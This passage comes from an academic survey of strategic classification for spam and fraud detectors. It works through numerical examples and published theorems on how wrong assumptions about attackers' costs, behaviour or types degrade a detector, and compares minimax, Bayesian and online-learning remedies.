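Both experiments priced human effort. Ke and colleagues assumed in 2016 that people evade filters largely by hand, and they knew of no general-purpose tool for automating it. Language models can now rewrite an email on request, so that assumption is out of date for text. If wages were the only cost, the volunteers' pay suggests that automation could save a spammer at most about a dollar for each version that gets through. That saving is negligible when one version goes to thousands of people, but it would matter far more to a phisher who writes a separate message for each victim, since the gain from a single target would have to cover the wage.

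Automation lowers some costs more than others. It makes transplanting code between Android apps quick, as Pierazzi and colleagues showed, but automatically rewriting an advertisement would not restore the sales lost to a weaker pitch. A script could send texts from a phone all night, but faking calls from many different people would still take many other phones or willing friends.

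## What happens when the assumed cost is wrong

Björkegren and colleagues expected even their badly inflated survey costs to produce a fairly good rule, but much smaller errors can do much more damage. A wrong cost does harm by changing which detector the defender chooses, so judging an error requires working out that choice and then the attacker's response.

### One score and one price

Suppose a detector scores each item and flags those that score θ or more. All malicious items start with a score of 10, and benign scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. An attacker has a cost of k = 2 for each point taken off the score and a gain of 4 if the item gets through. Benign senders do not alter their items.

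Getting just below the threshold θ costs the attacker 2 · (10 − θ), and the attacker does so only if this is less than 4. The attacker therefore evades any threshold above 8. At θ = 8 the attacker would only break even and leaves the item alone, so the detector catches it. At this threshold the detector also flags 20 percent of benign items.

To compare thresholds, let 10 percent of all items be malicious, and let a missed one do three times as much harm as a false positive, which costs F. The average loss per item is

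0.9 · F · (share of benign items flagged) + 0.1 · 3F · (share of malicious items missed).

At θ = 8 this comes to 0.18F. A defender who thinks each point costs the attacker k̂ sets the threshold at 10 − 4/k̂, unless flagging nothing and losing 0.30F looks better.

| Assumed cost per point | Threshold | Benign items flagged | Malicious items | Loss the defender expects | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
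| 1 | flags nothing | 0% | all get through | 0.30F | 0.30F |
| 1.5 | 7.33 | 27% | all caught | 0.24F | 0.24F |
| 1.8 | 7.78 | 22% | all caught | 0.20F | 0.20F |
| 2 (correct) | 8 | 20% | all caught | 0.18F | 0.18F |
| 2.1 | 8.10 | 19% | all get through | 0.17F | 0.47F |
| 4 | 9 | 10% | all get through | 0.09F | 0.39F |

The defender's loss jumps from 0.18F to 0.48F as soon as the assumed cost passes 2, because evasion then becomes profitable for every attacker at once. As the assumed cost rises further, the loss falls slowly because higher thresholds flag fewer benign items. A defender who overestimates the cost by 5 percent therefore loses more than one who overestimates it by 100 percent, and both would lose less with the detector switched off.

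A defender who underestimates the attacker's cost sets the threshold too low, and each point too low adds 0.09F in losses from false positives. This holds down to an assumed cost of 1.2, below which deterring the attacker appears to lose more than flagging nothing. A defender who assumes a cost of 1, for example, calculates that deterrence requires a threshold of 6, which would flag 40 percent of benign items and lose 0.36F. This defender therefore flags nothing and loses 0.30F, although a loss of 0.18F was possible.

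Overestimating the attacker's cost is also easier to discover than underestimating it. A defender who assumes a cost of 4 expects to catch every attack but misses them all, and complaints should soon reveal this. A defender who assumes 1.5 gets exactly the loss they expected. No attacker disguises anything at a threshold of 7.33, and the defender can't tell from the results that 8 would have worked too.

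The size of this jump in loss depends on the defender's own payoffs. If a missed item were twenty times as bad as a false positive, assuming a cost of 1 would produce a threshold of 6 and a loss of 0.36F, while assuming a cost of 4 would produce a loss of 2.09F. A mistake about the attacker's gain has the same effect, because the threshold depends only on the gain divided by the cost per point. Assuming a gain of 2 when it is actually 4 also leads to θ = 9. Kireev and colleagues made this kind of error when they used a small fixed budget in training on loan applications.

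### Attackers with different costs

The change is so abrupt because all the attackers have the same cost per point. Suppose instead that their costs are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, keeping the average at 2.

| Threshold | Share evading if all pay 2 | Loss | Share evading if costs vary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.33 | 0% | 0.24F | 0% | 0.24F |
| 7.6 | 0% | 0.22F | 17% | 0.27F |
| 8 | 0% | 0.18F | 50% | 0.33F |
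| 8.2 | 100% | 0.46F | 72% | 0.38F |
| 8.4 | 100% | 0.44F | 100% | 0.44F |

When attackers' costs vary, a small mistake in the threshold changes the loss only slightly. The best threshold is now 7.33, low enough to deter even the attackers with the lowest costs. A defender who knows the average cost exactly but treats it as everyone's cost chooses 8, lets half the attackers through and loses 0.33F, which is worse than flagging nothing. If costs ranged from 1 to 3, the average would still be 2, but no threshold would beat flagging nothing. The differences between participants in the Kenyan experiment suggest that a spread of that size is plausible.

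Differences in cost between people cause errors even when the defender knows every cost. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a selector who must apply one classifier to two groups. Changing features always costs one group at least as much as the other. Suppose applicants who score 5 or more deserve a place, and members of the advantaged group can raise their scores by up to 3 points, while members of the other group can raise theirs by at most 1.

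A threshold of 8 keeps out every undeserving applicant but rejects members of the disadvantaged group who score between 5 and 7. A threshold of 6 accepts every deserving applicant but admits members of the advantaged group who score between 3 and 5. Any threshold in between makes some errors of both kinds. Hu and colleagues find the same pattern in their model whenever the groups' costs differ. Lowering the disadvantaged group's costs with a subsidy can improve the selector's accuracy, but in some cases it leaves both groups worse off.

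### The wrong feature

A defender can also be right about the attacker's total cost but wrong about the cost of removing each feature. In the three-feature filter, the spammer pays $4 to remove the link and $1 each to remove the price word and the capitals. Suppose the defender instead believes that removing the link costs $1 and removing the price word costs $4.

This defender expects the spammer to remove the link, so they drop it from the rule and flag messages for which 2b + c is at least 2. This flags exactly the messages with a price word, because capitals alone score only 1. The defender thinks evading this rule costs $4, but the spammer removes the price word for $1 and keeps both the link and the capitals.

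| Rule | Cheapest way through | Cost | Left from the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original: 3a + 2b + c at least 4 | remove price word and capitals | $2 | $3 |
| mistaken: 2b + c at least 2 | remove price word | $1 | $4 |
| flag any message with the link | remove link | $4 | $1 |
| stricter original: 3a + 2b + c at least 3 | remove link and one other | $5 | nothing |

The defender's adjustment halves the cost of evasion, so leaving the filter alone would have been better. Flagging only the link would have made evasion cost $4 and stopped any spammer who earned $4 or less per message.

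The mistaken prices add up to $6, the same as the real ones, so raising or lowering all the estimates together would not have helped. If the defender had got every price wrong by the same factor, the link would still have looked like the most expensive feature to remove, and only the threshold would have been in doubt. An error in the relative prices, by contrast, changes which features the detector relies on.

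### Perfect under one cost, useless under another

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show how small an error in the assumed cost can ruin a detector in strategic classification, where deserving people also respond to the classifier. They consider someone who must choose a linear classifier once, before seeing how people respond.

Their Theorem 3.1 starts from any two distance costs with different cost matrices, however similar, and any share s of deserving people up to one half. It states that some population exists with two properties:

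- For each cost, some linear classifier makes no errors once people have responded.
- Every classifier that is perfect under the one cost makes errors on a share s of people under the other, and every classifier that is perfect under the other makes errors on a share 1 − s under the one.

The second property corrects the last part of the printed theorem, which names the same cost twice and so implies that a classifier has both no errors and many errors under the same conditions. The proof shows that the errors arise under the cost the classifier was not designed for.

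A small example has the same structure as the proof. Deserving people start with a score of 0.3 and undeserving people with −0.3, and the classifier accepts anyone whose score reaches the threshold. Everyone can raise their score by up to 2 points if the cost of moving is low, but only by up to 1 point if it is high.

| True cost | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| cheap (up to 2 points) | the deserving can reach 2.3 and the undeserving 1.7, so there are no errors | everyone gets in |
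| expensive (up to 1 point) | the deserving can reach only 1.3, so nobody gets in | the deserving can reach 1.3 and the undeserving 0.7, so there are no errors |

If half the people are deserving, a threshold chosen for the wrong cost misclassifies half of all people, which is no better than tossing a coin. If only a tenth are deserving, a threshold that assumes a high cost of moving misclassifies 90 percent of people when the actual cost is low.

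The example works because the two groups are 0.6 points apart, while the defender is wrong by 1 point about how far people can move. If the groups started at 1 and −1, a threshold of 1.5 would make no errors under either cost. For any mistake about the cost matrix, the proof constructs a population whose groups are closer together than the mistake. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that, without some knowledge of the data, nobody can guarantee the performance of a classifier built for one assumed cost. They also note that the damage fades only gradually for populations close to the constructed one, although the theorem does not imply that real populations look like it.

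The theorem also applies only partly to spam, because legitimate senders don't change their messages in response to the filter. If the two possible costs differ only in their general level, the defender can pick the strictest threshold that still passes all legitimate mail. If any threshold is perfect under the lower cost, this one is, and it stays perfect under the higher cost because spammers can then change their messages less. But if a filter relies entirely on one feature because it seems costly to change, and that feature is actually the cheap one, every spammer gets through.

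### Two overlapping groups

Theorem 3.2 concerns a less contrived population. Two groups of equal size have normally distributed features, centred on μ₀ for the deserving and −μ₀ for the undeserving, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Everyone can raise their score by the same maximum amount. A defender who knows that amount raises the threshold by that much and is as accurate as if nobody had changed their score.

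A defender who assumes the wrong cost raises the threshold by the wrong amount. Let Σ be the true cost matrix and Σ̂ the assumed one. The error in the predicted movement, measured along the line between the two centres, is

ε = u* · | ‖μ₀‖_*,Σ̂ − ‖μ₀‖_*,Σ | / ‖μ₀‖,

where u* is the largest distance a person will pay for and ‖μ₀‖_* is the dual norm, the most that one unit of cost can add to the score. The extra share of people that the classifier gets wrong is

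Φ(‖μ₀‖/σ) − ½ · [Φ((‖μ₀‖ − ε)/σ) + Φ((‖μ₀‖ + ε)/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula follows from moving the boundary a distance ε away from the midpoint. One group then lies closer to the boundary by ε and the other lies further away by the same amount.

With ‖μ₀‖ = 3 and σ = 1, the centres are six standard deviations apart, and a defender who knows the cost gets only 0.1 percent of people wrong. The errors grow slowly and then quickly:

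| Error in predicted movement, ε | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 41.9 |

At ε = 3 the boundary passes through the centre of one group and splits it in half. As ε grows further, the classifier gives nearly everyone the same label, and the increase in its error rate approaches 50 percentage points.

Suppose, as in the one-score game, that acceptance is worth 4 and moving one unit costs 2, so people can move 2 units. A defender who assumes a cost of 4 per unit expects them to move 1 unit, so ε = 1. A defender who assumes a cost of 1 expects 4 units, so ε = 2. The last column below repeats the calculation for a spam filter, where only the malicious half moves and the defender picks the threshold that would be best if the assumed cost were right.

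| Assumed price | Expected movement | Errors if both groups move | Errors if only the malicious group moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 2 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 7.9% | 8.0% |

Knowing the correct cost undoes the effect of gaming when both groups move, but not when only attackers do. Assuming the wrong cost does damage in both cases. Halving the cost is worse than doubling it here, the reverse of the one-score game, because halving raises the expected movement from 2 to 4, while doubling lowers it only from 2 to 1. The damage also doesn't jump suddenly as it does in the one-score game, because attackers' original scores vary and a slightly wrong threshold lets only some of them through.

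Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld worry most about features that cost little to change because ε depends on the inverse of the price. If the detector used a single feature and the defender overestimated its price by 0.1, ε would be 0.004 for a true price of 10 and 20 for a true price of 0.1. With many features, small mistakes about cost also add up. In their numerical examples, the defender gets every entry of the cost matrix wrong by the same proportion, and the extra errors climb towards 50 points as the number of features grows. The same proportional mistake corresponds to a longer distance when features cost little to change, because people can move further.

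Deliberately underestimating the cost is not a safe choice when people whom the classifier should accept also respond to it. The defender then sets the threshold too high, and these people find it too costly to reach. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend training against a set of plausible costs instead.

### Random errors in a review-spam experiment

Both theorems concern mistakes that matter a great deal by construction or by calculation. Hardt and colleagues tried more ordinary mistakes on 7,076 reviews from the Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They built their classifier on an assumed cost, then let simulated people respond according to a different one:

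c_true(x, x') = (1 − m) · max(0, α · (x' − x)) + m · ‖x' − x‖².

Here α lists the true cost weights of the 15 features, and m is the weight of a squared-distance term that the assumed cost lacked. The assumed cost also replaced α with α', which is α plus random noise. In the test that varied how far people were willing to move, the angle between α and α' was about 23 degrees. In the spam example, giving the three removals equal cost weights produces an angle of 35 degrees from the true weights, and swapping the weights of the link and the price word produces one of 60 degrees.

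Their classifier did better than a linear support vector machine that ignored gaming, even when gaming was modest and the cost contained both kinds of error. They also built hybrids by mixing the assumed prices with the support vector machine's learned weights. Several hybrids balanced accuracy on unaltered reviews and resistance to gaming better than either classifier alone.

The experiment supports using a rough cost rather than none. It compared the rough cost only with a method that had no cost, so it does not measure how much the wrong cost loses compared with the right one. Random noise spread over 15 features is also unlikely to fall in the most harmful direction, whereas an expert who misunderstands a spammer's business could easily be wrong about the one feature that matters most. The reviews were real, but the responses were calculated with the best-response formula.

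### Attackers who do not best-respond

A defender who has the right cost can still predict the wrong behaviour. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) examines the assumption that everyone knows the classifier and responds optimally. Under this assumption, people either move exactly to the threshold or stay where they are, so scores should pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it.

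The distribution of real scores often has no jump at the cut-off. FICO credit scores from 2003 had no visible jump at 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, although lenders also used other information and other cut-offs. Restaurant ratings on Yelp had no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores on New York's school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, because teachers who knew the mark adjusted their pupils' results. The jumps disappeared after the grading was reformed, which suggests that the pupils could not aim for the mark that precisely themselves.

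Varying the cost across people doesn't solve this problem. It smooths the defender's losses, as in the table above, but a person's cost affects only whether they move, and everyone who moves still has the same target. Allowing people to respond approximately removes the pile at the threshold, but still leaves out the real people who stop short of it.

The assumption also affects predictions about retraining. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a defender who repeatedly fits the best threshold to the latest data. If everybody responds optimally, some threshold is stable, meaning it is the best one for the data it produces. If even a tiny random share of people never respond, no threshold is stable. Responders leave the zone just short of the threshold, so only people who never respond remain there, and the defender moves the threshold to classify them better. The responders then adjust, and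 the threshold swings back and forth.

The one-score game has a similar cycle, but it restarts when the attackers give up evading. If attackers sit just below 10, retraining lowers the threshold slightly to catch them, and they lower their scores again. This continues until the threshold reaches 8, where evasion is no longer worthwhile. The attackers go back to sending items that score 10, and the next round of training raises the threshold to 10. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter swung between two levels for much the same reason.

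Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for a defender who plans ahead instead of retraining, assuming optimal responses gives a threshold at least as strict as assuming any other behaviour in a broad class. The result covers decisions based on a single score, and people who never spend more than acceptance is worth to them and never lose out when the threshold becomes easier. Within this class, assuming optimal responses also imposes the highest average cost on deserving people who want to be accepted. In the one-score game, a defender who expects every attacker to respond chooses a threshold of 8 and loses 0.18F. But if more than 40 percent of attackers never disguise anything, a threshold of 10 is better because it catches all of them and flags no benign items.

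### Noisy and biased responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative called noisy response. Each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, so some move too far and others not far enough. Suppose each attacker in the one-score game misjudges the threshold by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Threshold | Loss if attackers know it | Loss if attackers misjudge it |
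|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18F | 0.18F |
| 8.1 | 0.47F | 0.19F |
| 9 | 0.39F | 0.23F |
| 10 | 0.30F | 0.15F |

Around half the attackers think the threshold is higher than it is, and the detector catches them. The cliff at 8 disappears, and the best threshold moves up to 10. This agrees with the paper's simulations, where more noise led to a less strict threshold.

Relying on these mistakes to stop spam would be risky. The modelled attackers treat their guesses as exact, but a real attacker who knew the guess was rough could take off an extra point for safety. Real attackers can also try again after a failure, and Ke and colleagues' volunteers got past the filter more often with practice.

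Noise adds another quantity that the defender has to estimate. For people with m features whose noise has standard deviation σ, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a defender who assumes σ̃ instead makes at most

√(|σ² − σ̃²| · m / min(σ², σ̃²))

more errors, as a share of all people, than one who knows σ. The bound is reassuring only for very accurate estimates. With a single feature and an estimate of σ that is 10 percent too high, it allows 46 percentage points of extra errors. Getting it down to 5 points requires knowing the variance to within 0.25 percent. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the bound does not establish that, and it assumes that the defender knows the cost function exactly. The paper suggests surveying people about how they perceive the classifier, which would be difficult with fraudsters.

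Mistakes can also be systematic. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and probabilities. They distinguish two ways in which a classifier designed for rational people can fail:

- **Over-defence:** people who would profit from changing their features don't do it, so the classifier is stricter than necessary and rejects deserving people.
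- **Under-defence:** people change their features more than a rational person would, and get past a classifier that expected them to stop.

One of their examples is that investors often react more strongly to a possible loss of $80 than to an equally likely gain of $100. Such investors give a dollar lost more weight than $1.25 gained. If attackers in the one-score game counted costs at 1.25 times their value, each point would seem to cost 2.5, and a threshold of 8.4 would deter them. The defender's loss would be 0.14F instead of 0.18F. In this respect a bias has the same effect as a different cost function, and a defender who measured costs from people's behaviour would already have included it.

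Under-defence is more dangerous. With a simple threshold, overshooting by an attacker who would have got through anyway makes no difference. The damage comes from attackers who accept a cost greater than the value of success, and the class of behaviour studied by Jagadeesan and colleagues excludes them. If the attackers at θ = 8 were willing to accept a cost slightly above 4, because they overrated their chances or feared losing an account, all of them would evade and the loss would rise to 0.48F.

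The general propositions add little to these examples, because Lv and colleagues assume that the gap between rational and real behaviour is large enough to matter and then conclude that it causes errors. The psychological evidence they cite is about investors and patients, and a spammer who sends a million messages and counts the sales may behave more like the rational attacker than those groups do.

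### Costs that change after the detector goes live

A cost estimate can also be right when the detector is deployed and become wrong later, because people adapt to what the detector measures. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The colleges' new criteria had changed what it cost applicants to improve each part of an application.

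Their model has two rounds. In the first, the selector knows the applicants' costs and chooses a linear classifier. In the second, new applicants face costs that depend on that classifier, and the selector can predict these costs only within a range. In most of the experiments, each feature has a random factor ω whose possible values depend on the weight the first classifier gave that feature. An ω of 2 halves the cost of changing the feature.

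In simulations based partly on college admissions data, a selector who anticipated this did somewhat worse in the first round but better in the second. Its overall loss was lower, partly because its first choice had pushed later prices in a direction that discouraged gaming. Alhanouti and colleagues acknowledge that real prices may not follow the mathematical form their method requires, and that users would have to approximate.

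It is hard to guess whether a spam or fraud detector will raise or lower attackers' costs. Heavier demand for aged accounts could raise their price, while a detector that relies on suspicious links gives someone a reason to write software that disguises them. Suppose that in the one-score game the defender correctly sets the threshold at 8 when the cost per point is 2, and such software then halves that cost to 1. Evasion now costs 2 and still earns 4, so every attacker gets through, and the defender's loss rises from 0.18F to 0.48F.

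## Choosing a detector when the cost is unknown

A detector built on a rough estimate of the attacker's cost can perform poorly. Levanon and Rosenfeld reran Hardt and colleagues' review-spam experiment, in which the true cost mixes in a squared distance that Hardt's method ignores. A standard classifier got 81 percent of reviews right before anyone responded to it and about 54 percent afterwards. Hardt's method got about 69 percent when the squared part was tiny, but fell quickly to 50 percent as that part grew. A classifier trained with the correct cost got about 80 percent for most mixtures.

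Defenders rarely know the attacker's true costs. They can prepare for the worst case in a plausible range of costs, average over several kinds of attacker, or deploy a detector and learn from how attackers react.

### Preparing for every plausible cost

Suppose the defender is confident only that the true cost lies in some set C. The minimax approach picks the detector whose worst loss over that set is smallest:

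min over detectors f of [ max over costs c in C of the loss of f when people respond to c ].

Levanon and Rosenfeld tried this on an artificial population in which the centres of the deserving and undeserving groups were 1.2 units apart. The cost of moving was a price multiplied by the squared distance. The true price was 0.5, but the defender estimated it at 2. A classifier built on that estimate was 74 percent accurate, one built to handle every price from 0.3 to 3.7 was 91 percent accurate, and one built on the true price was nearly 100 percent accurate.

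The 91 percent is not a worst case. Acceptance is worth 2 in the model, so people could move 2 units at the true price, but the prices in the set allow anything from 0.7 to 2.6 units. No threshold works well across that range when the groups are only 1.2 apart. By a rough calculation, a threshold in the middle would be less than 60 percent accurate at either end. The method is also not guaranteed to find the best classifier, because the loss is not convex and training can get stuck.

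Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld supply that guarantee for linear classifiers. They assume that the cost of changing each feature lies between a known minimum and maximum. For a fixed classifier, these costs affect the loss only through the largest change in score that people are willing to make, which is u* times the dual norm of the weights. Their procedure for finding the worst cost sorts the training examples and checks the loss wherever its slope changes, but checking the smallest and largest values of this quantity would be enough. Each example's hinge loss is a convex function of the quantity, so the total loss is too, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. The worst case therefore has either every feature's cost at its minimum or every feature's cost at its maximum.

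Finding the best weights is harder. For a single known cost, a dual-norm penalty makes the loss convex when deserving people also respond, but the right penalty depends on the cost, and here the defender doesn't know the cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore put the penalty inside the maximum, so that each cost comes with its own:

min over β of max over c in C of [ loss under c + λ · u* · ‖β‖_*,c ].

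The multiplier λ can be the same for every cost, as long as it is at least the share of deserving people. The bracketed term for each cost is then convex in β, so their maximum is convex too. A single L2 penalty outside the maximum would have to be large enough for the lowest cost in the set.

In each round of training, the defender finds the worst cost for the current weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss under that cost. After T rounds, the worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable by at most an amount proportional to T^(−1/2), so halving that amount takes four times as many rounds. A similar error term shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. For data too large to process at once, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give a version that works on small samples and converges almost as fast.

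The best achievable worst case may still be bad. In the earlier example, deserving people start at 0.3 and undeserving people at −0.3. Suppose the defender doesn't know whether everyone can raise their score by 1 point or by 2. If the set contains both possibilities, every threshold misclassifies half the people in one of the two cases, so the minimax classifier's worst case is no better than random guessing. If the defender can narrow the range to between 1.4 and 1.9 points, a threshold of 1.65 makes no errors. The method still needs decent estimates of cost, but it can use a range where other methods need a single figure.

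The minimax approach is much simpler for spam filters. When only attackers respond to the detector, lower costs can only increase the loss, so the worst case is always the lowest cost in the set. The defender can therefore build the minimax detector by assuming every cost is at the lower end of its range. This follows Kireev and colleagues' argument about lower bounds and carries the same risk of false positives.

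In the one-score game, evading the detector is worth 4 to the attacker. If the defender knows only that the attacker's cost per point lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the minimax threshold is 7.33 and the defender loses 0.24F whatever the true cost in that range. A defender who knew that the cost was 2 would lose only 0.18F.

The guarantee still holds if the cost drifts over time, as long as it stays inside the set. Outside the set, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give no guarantee. They conjecture that performance would decline gradually under suitable smoothness assumptions, but leave this open. The one-score game is not smooth, so its loss can jump. If the true cost per point is 1.4, evading the threshold of 7.33 costs about $3.73 and earns $4, so every attacker gets through and the loss rises to 0.54F.

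### Averaging over types of attacker

The minimax defender gives an unlikely cost as much influence as a likely one. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau use probabilities instead. Attackers come in several types. Type i earns U_i(v) from an undetected attack with feature values v and loses D_i(v) if the defender detects it. The defender knows these payoffs and the prior probability p_i of each type, but can't tell which type sent a given item. Games with such private information are called Bayesian games. The payoffs can include the cost of preparing an attack, which lowers U_i and raises D_i.

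As in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender randomises. If the defender detects v with probability π, a type-i attacker expects to earn U_i − π(U_i + D_i). To keep this at or below some limit G_i, the defender needs

π ≥ (U_i − G_i) / (U_i + D_i).

With several types, the defender calculates this for each type and uses the highest result, or zero if all the results are negative. The defender then only has to decide how much to let each type earn. A higher G_i gives type i more profit but reduces false positives.

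Here is an invented example with two types of thief, two possible payments and no penalty for detection.

| Payment | Worth to type 1 | Worth to type 2 | Detection probability if G = ($40, $10) | Detection probability if G = ($40, $30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $20 | 60% | 60% |
| B | $30 | $50 | 80% | 40% |

Type 1 determines the detection rate for payment A, and type 2 determines the rate for payment B. If the defender comes to believe type 2 is rare, blocking so many honest customers to catch that type no longer makes sense. The defender might raise G₂ from $10 to $30, which halves the detection rate for payment B.

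Roussillon and Loiseau found the same compromise in a simulation with 101 possible attacks, numbered 0 to 100. Type 1 attackers gained more from high-numbered attacks and type 2 from low-numbered ones. When the two types were equally common, type 1 got higher-value attacks past the defender than when it was the only type, because the defender had less reason to concentrate on it. When type 1 made up 95 percent of attackers, it was almost as constrained as when alone, and the rare type 2 did well. Type 2 also benefited because some of its best attacks looked like the behaviour of ordinary users, who clustered around 20.

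To choose the limits G_i, the defender needs a sample of legitimate items and a count of how many attacks came from each type of attacker. The defender doesn't need the features of past attacks, because the model predicts them from the payoffs. In simulations with four types and about 524,000 possible inputs, as few as 100 samples gave nearly optimal detectors. But the defender must know what every possible input is worth to every type, which is much more information than a cost range for each feature.

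A wrong prior does less damage than a wrong cost. A fixed detector's expected loss is the average of its losses against each attacker type, weighted by the prior, so it changes in proportion to the error in the prior. Suppose that in the one-score game some attackers have a cost of 1.5 per point and the rest have a cost of 2. A threshold of 8 stops only those with a cost of 2, and a threshold of 7.33 stops both groups. The stricter threshold is better if more than 20 percent of attackers have a cost of 1.5.

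| Share of attackers who pay 1.5 | Loss at threshold 8 | Loss at threshold 7.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18F | 0.24F |
| 10% | 0.21F | 0.24F |
| 20% | 0.24F | 0.24F |
| 50% | 0.33F | 0.24F |

A defender who believes the share is 10 percent when it is really 50 percent picks a threshold of 8 and loses 0.09F more than necessary. The opposite mistake adds only 0.03F to the loss. Leaving out an attacker type is worse. If every attacker's cost turned out to be 1 per point, they would all get past either threshold.

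The prior is also the easiest part of the model for a defender to correct. Roussillon and Loiseau give a method that adjusts the limits after each item if the defender then learns which type of attacker sent it. The method never corrects the payoffs, so any mistake about a type's costs remains. An earlier Bayesian game, by Großhans and colleagues in 2013, concerned regression, where the defender predicts a number instead of a label.

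### Learning from reactions

Spam filters and fraud detectors change often, so the defender can watch how people react to one version and adjust the next. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a defender who sees only the features people submit, not their original features or their costs. One person arrives in each round and responds optimally to the current linear classifier, and costs may differ widely from person to person.

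For a broad family of costs, Dong and colleagues give an efficient method whose average Stackelberg regret per round shrinks towards zero. Stackelberg regret is the difference between the defender's total loss and the total loss of the best single classifier chosen in hindsight, allowing for how people would have responded to that classifier.

Two features of the model make this easier. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that only people with the unfavourable label respond, which suits spam filtering. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that these people want the best possible score whether or not it changes their classification, like the sender in Brückner and Scheffer's games. Their behaviour therefore changes smoothly with the classifier, so small adjustments to it have small effects.

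Ahmadi and colleagues drop the second simplification. In their model, people care only about being accepted, and the longest distance they will move, α, is the same for everyone but unknown. They first show that the perceptron, a classic method that corrects its weights after each mistake, can switch back and forth between two classifiers forever with only three people, although a perfect classifier exists.

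Their own method guesses α and accepts only people who are at least that far beyond the dividing line. Two signs reveal a bad guess:

- If the guess is too high, some people who start just beyond the line can't reach the threshold. They stay in the zone between the line and the threshold, which would be empty if the guess were right. One person in that zone is enough to reject the guess.
- If the guess is much too low, the number of mistakes eventually exceeds a limit that Ahmadi and colleagues calculate.

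Each rejected guess halves the remaining range, so the defender has a good estimate after a few rejections. The total number of mistakes is bounded, but the bound can be large. For example, if the largest input has length 10 and the groups are at least 1 unit from the dividing line, the method may make 441 mistakes before it rejects an initial guess of zero.

This search works for an L2 cost. When each feature has its own cost, Ahmadi and colleagues make it work only in a special case. They can handle people whose reach differs, but only within a narrow range that the defender knows.

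The empty zone is also an unreliable signal. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that real scores often have no such gap, and a single person who doesn't respond would make the defender reject a correct guess. Legitimate senders don't change their mail to suit a filter, so a test for a spam filter would at least have to leave them out.

In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) give each person a different reach and study how much the defender needs to see. The defender has a list of candidate rules, one of which would make no mistakes even after people respond to it. After each round, the defender learns the person's true label. The table gives the number of mistakes a defender may have to make in the worst case.

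| What the defender sees | Worst-case mistakes | With 1,024 candidate rules |
|---|---|---|
| original features before choosing the rule, altered features after | logarithm of the number of rules | 10 |
| both, but only after choosing | about the number of rules | about 1,000 |
| altered features only | about the number of rules | about 1,000 |
| neither | about the number of rules | about 1,000 |

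In the first case, the defender ranks the rules by how far this person would have to move to satisfy each one, and uses the rule in the middle. Each mistake then eliminates half the list. If an undeserving person gets in, every rule that is at least as easy to satisfy must also be wrong. If a deserving person fails, every rule that is at least as hard to satisfy must also be wrong.

If the defender can't see people's original features, a mistake may eliminate only one candidate rule or none. Suppose each rule accepts exactly one of a thousand locations, all 1 unit from a central point. If the defender rejects everyone, it turns away a deserving person at the centre who could have reached the right location, and it learns nothing about which location that was. If the defender accepts one location, an undeserving person already there gets in, and the defender can eliminate only the rule that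 accepts that location.

A spam filter usually sees only the altered message, which puts it in the third row. Shao and colleagues also assume that everyone can move a certain distance in any direction. When the possible changes don't follow a distance, as with word substitutions and transplanted code, even a defender who sees the original features first may have to make a number of mistakes roughly proportional to the length of the list. These are worst cases, and a defender with a reasonable starting rule might do much better.

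### Attackers who hold back

All three learning methods treat each reaction as an honest response to the current detector. An attacker who expects the detector to change may prefer to mislead the defender. Against Ahmadi and colleagues' search, a spammer could deliberately send one message whose score falls in the zone that should be empty. The filter would flag it, but the defender would conclude that the current guess about spammers' reach was too high. Every later guess would then be lower, which would make the threshold easier to pass.

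Attackers can also gain by not evading while the defender tests a threshold. Suppose attackers in the one-score game pay 1.5 per point. The defender hopes the cost is 2, tries a threshold of 8 for three rounds, and will keep it if nobody evades. Evading costs 3 and earns 4. Attackers who evade in the first round make a profit of 1 per item, but the defender then lowers the threshold to 7.33, which removes the profit. Attackers who wait three rounds earn nothing during the test, but then make 1 per item for as long as the threshold stays at 8.

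A single attacker with many items to send can benefit from deceiving the defender by waiting until the test is over to evade. Many independent spammers can't easily agree to do this, since each would profit from evading during the test while the others wait. Deception is therefore more of a danger from a few large fraud operations than from many small spammers. It is also less useful if the defender keeps monitoring after the test.

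Choosing the detector partly at random and keeping it secret might make it harder to game. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies randomised learners, and *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies disclosure. Randomising did little to improve the worst case in Shao and colleagues' model.

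### The remedies compared

| | Cost set | Prior over types | Learning from reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | a price range for each feature, labelled examples | each type's payoffs for every input, the share of each type, legitimate items | repeated deployments, true labels, at least the altered features in most versions |
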